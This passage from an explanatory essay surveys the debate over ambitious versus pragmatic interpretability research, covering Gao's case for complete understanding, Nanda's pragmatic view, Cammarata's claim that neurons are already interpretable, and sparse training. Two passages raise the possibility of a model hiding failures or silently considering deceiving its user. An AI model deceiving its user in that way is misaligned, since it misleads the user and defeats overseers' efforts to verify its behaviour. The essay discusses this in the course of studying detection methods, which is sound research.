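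Some researchers still defend the aim of understanding models completely. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on this kind of research, and named Chris Olah and Leo Gao among them. Barez and colleagues summarise Gao's argument that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception. To measure progress, Gao proposes starting with lenient tests of features and circuits and making them stricter as methods improve. Gao says current tools fall far short of what a complete understanding would require.

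A different objection is that usefulness is a poor guide to basic science. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the applications of their theories and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues describe ambitious research as "one bet among several" rather than calling for it to stop, and they want its results judged by what they make possible.

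*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of Goodfire, questions the premise that the full aim is out of reach. It argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In InceptionV1, an older image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With a later, improved architecture and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them are. Cammarata also believes that most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters are now understandable. If so, researchers could study a network's own neurons and avoid the errors that SAEs and transcoders introduce. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Interpretable neurons also wouldn't settle which algorithm a network uses, since two circuits fit the four-unit example even though every unit in it has a clear meaning.

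How much decomposition is necessary depends on the claim. One good intervention on an intermediate result can be enough to show that the model worked out that result and used it. But to show that a model did not silently consider deceiving its user, a researcher has to account for nearly everything that could have influenced the answer. Gao's argument is strongest for claims like this, which practical methods can at best make more probable.

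Another option is to train models that are easier to decompose, for example by forcing most of their weights to be zero. Barez and colleagues see this as possible common ground between the two camps, but think it is unclear whether anyone can ever understand such models completely. In late 2025, Nanda and colleagues saw some progress but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models.
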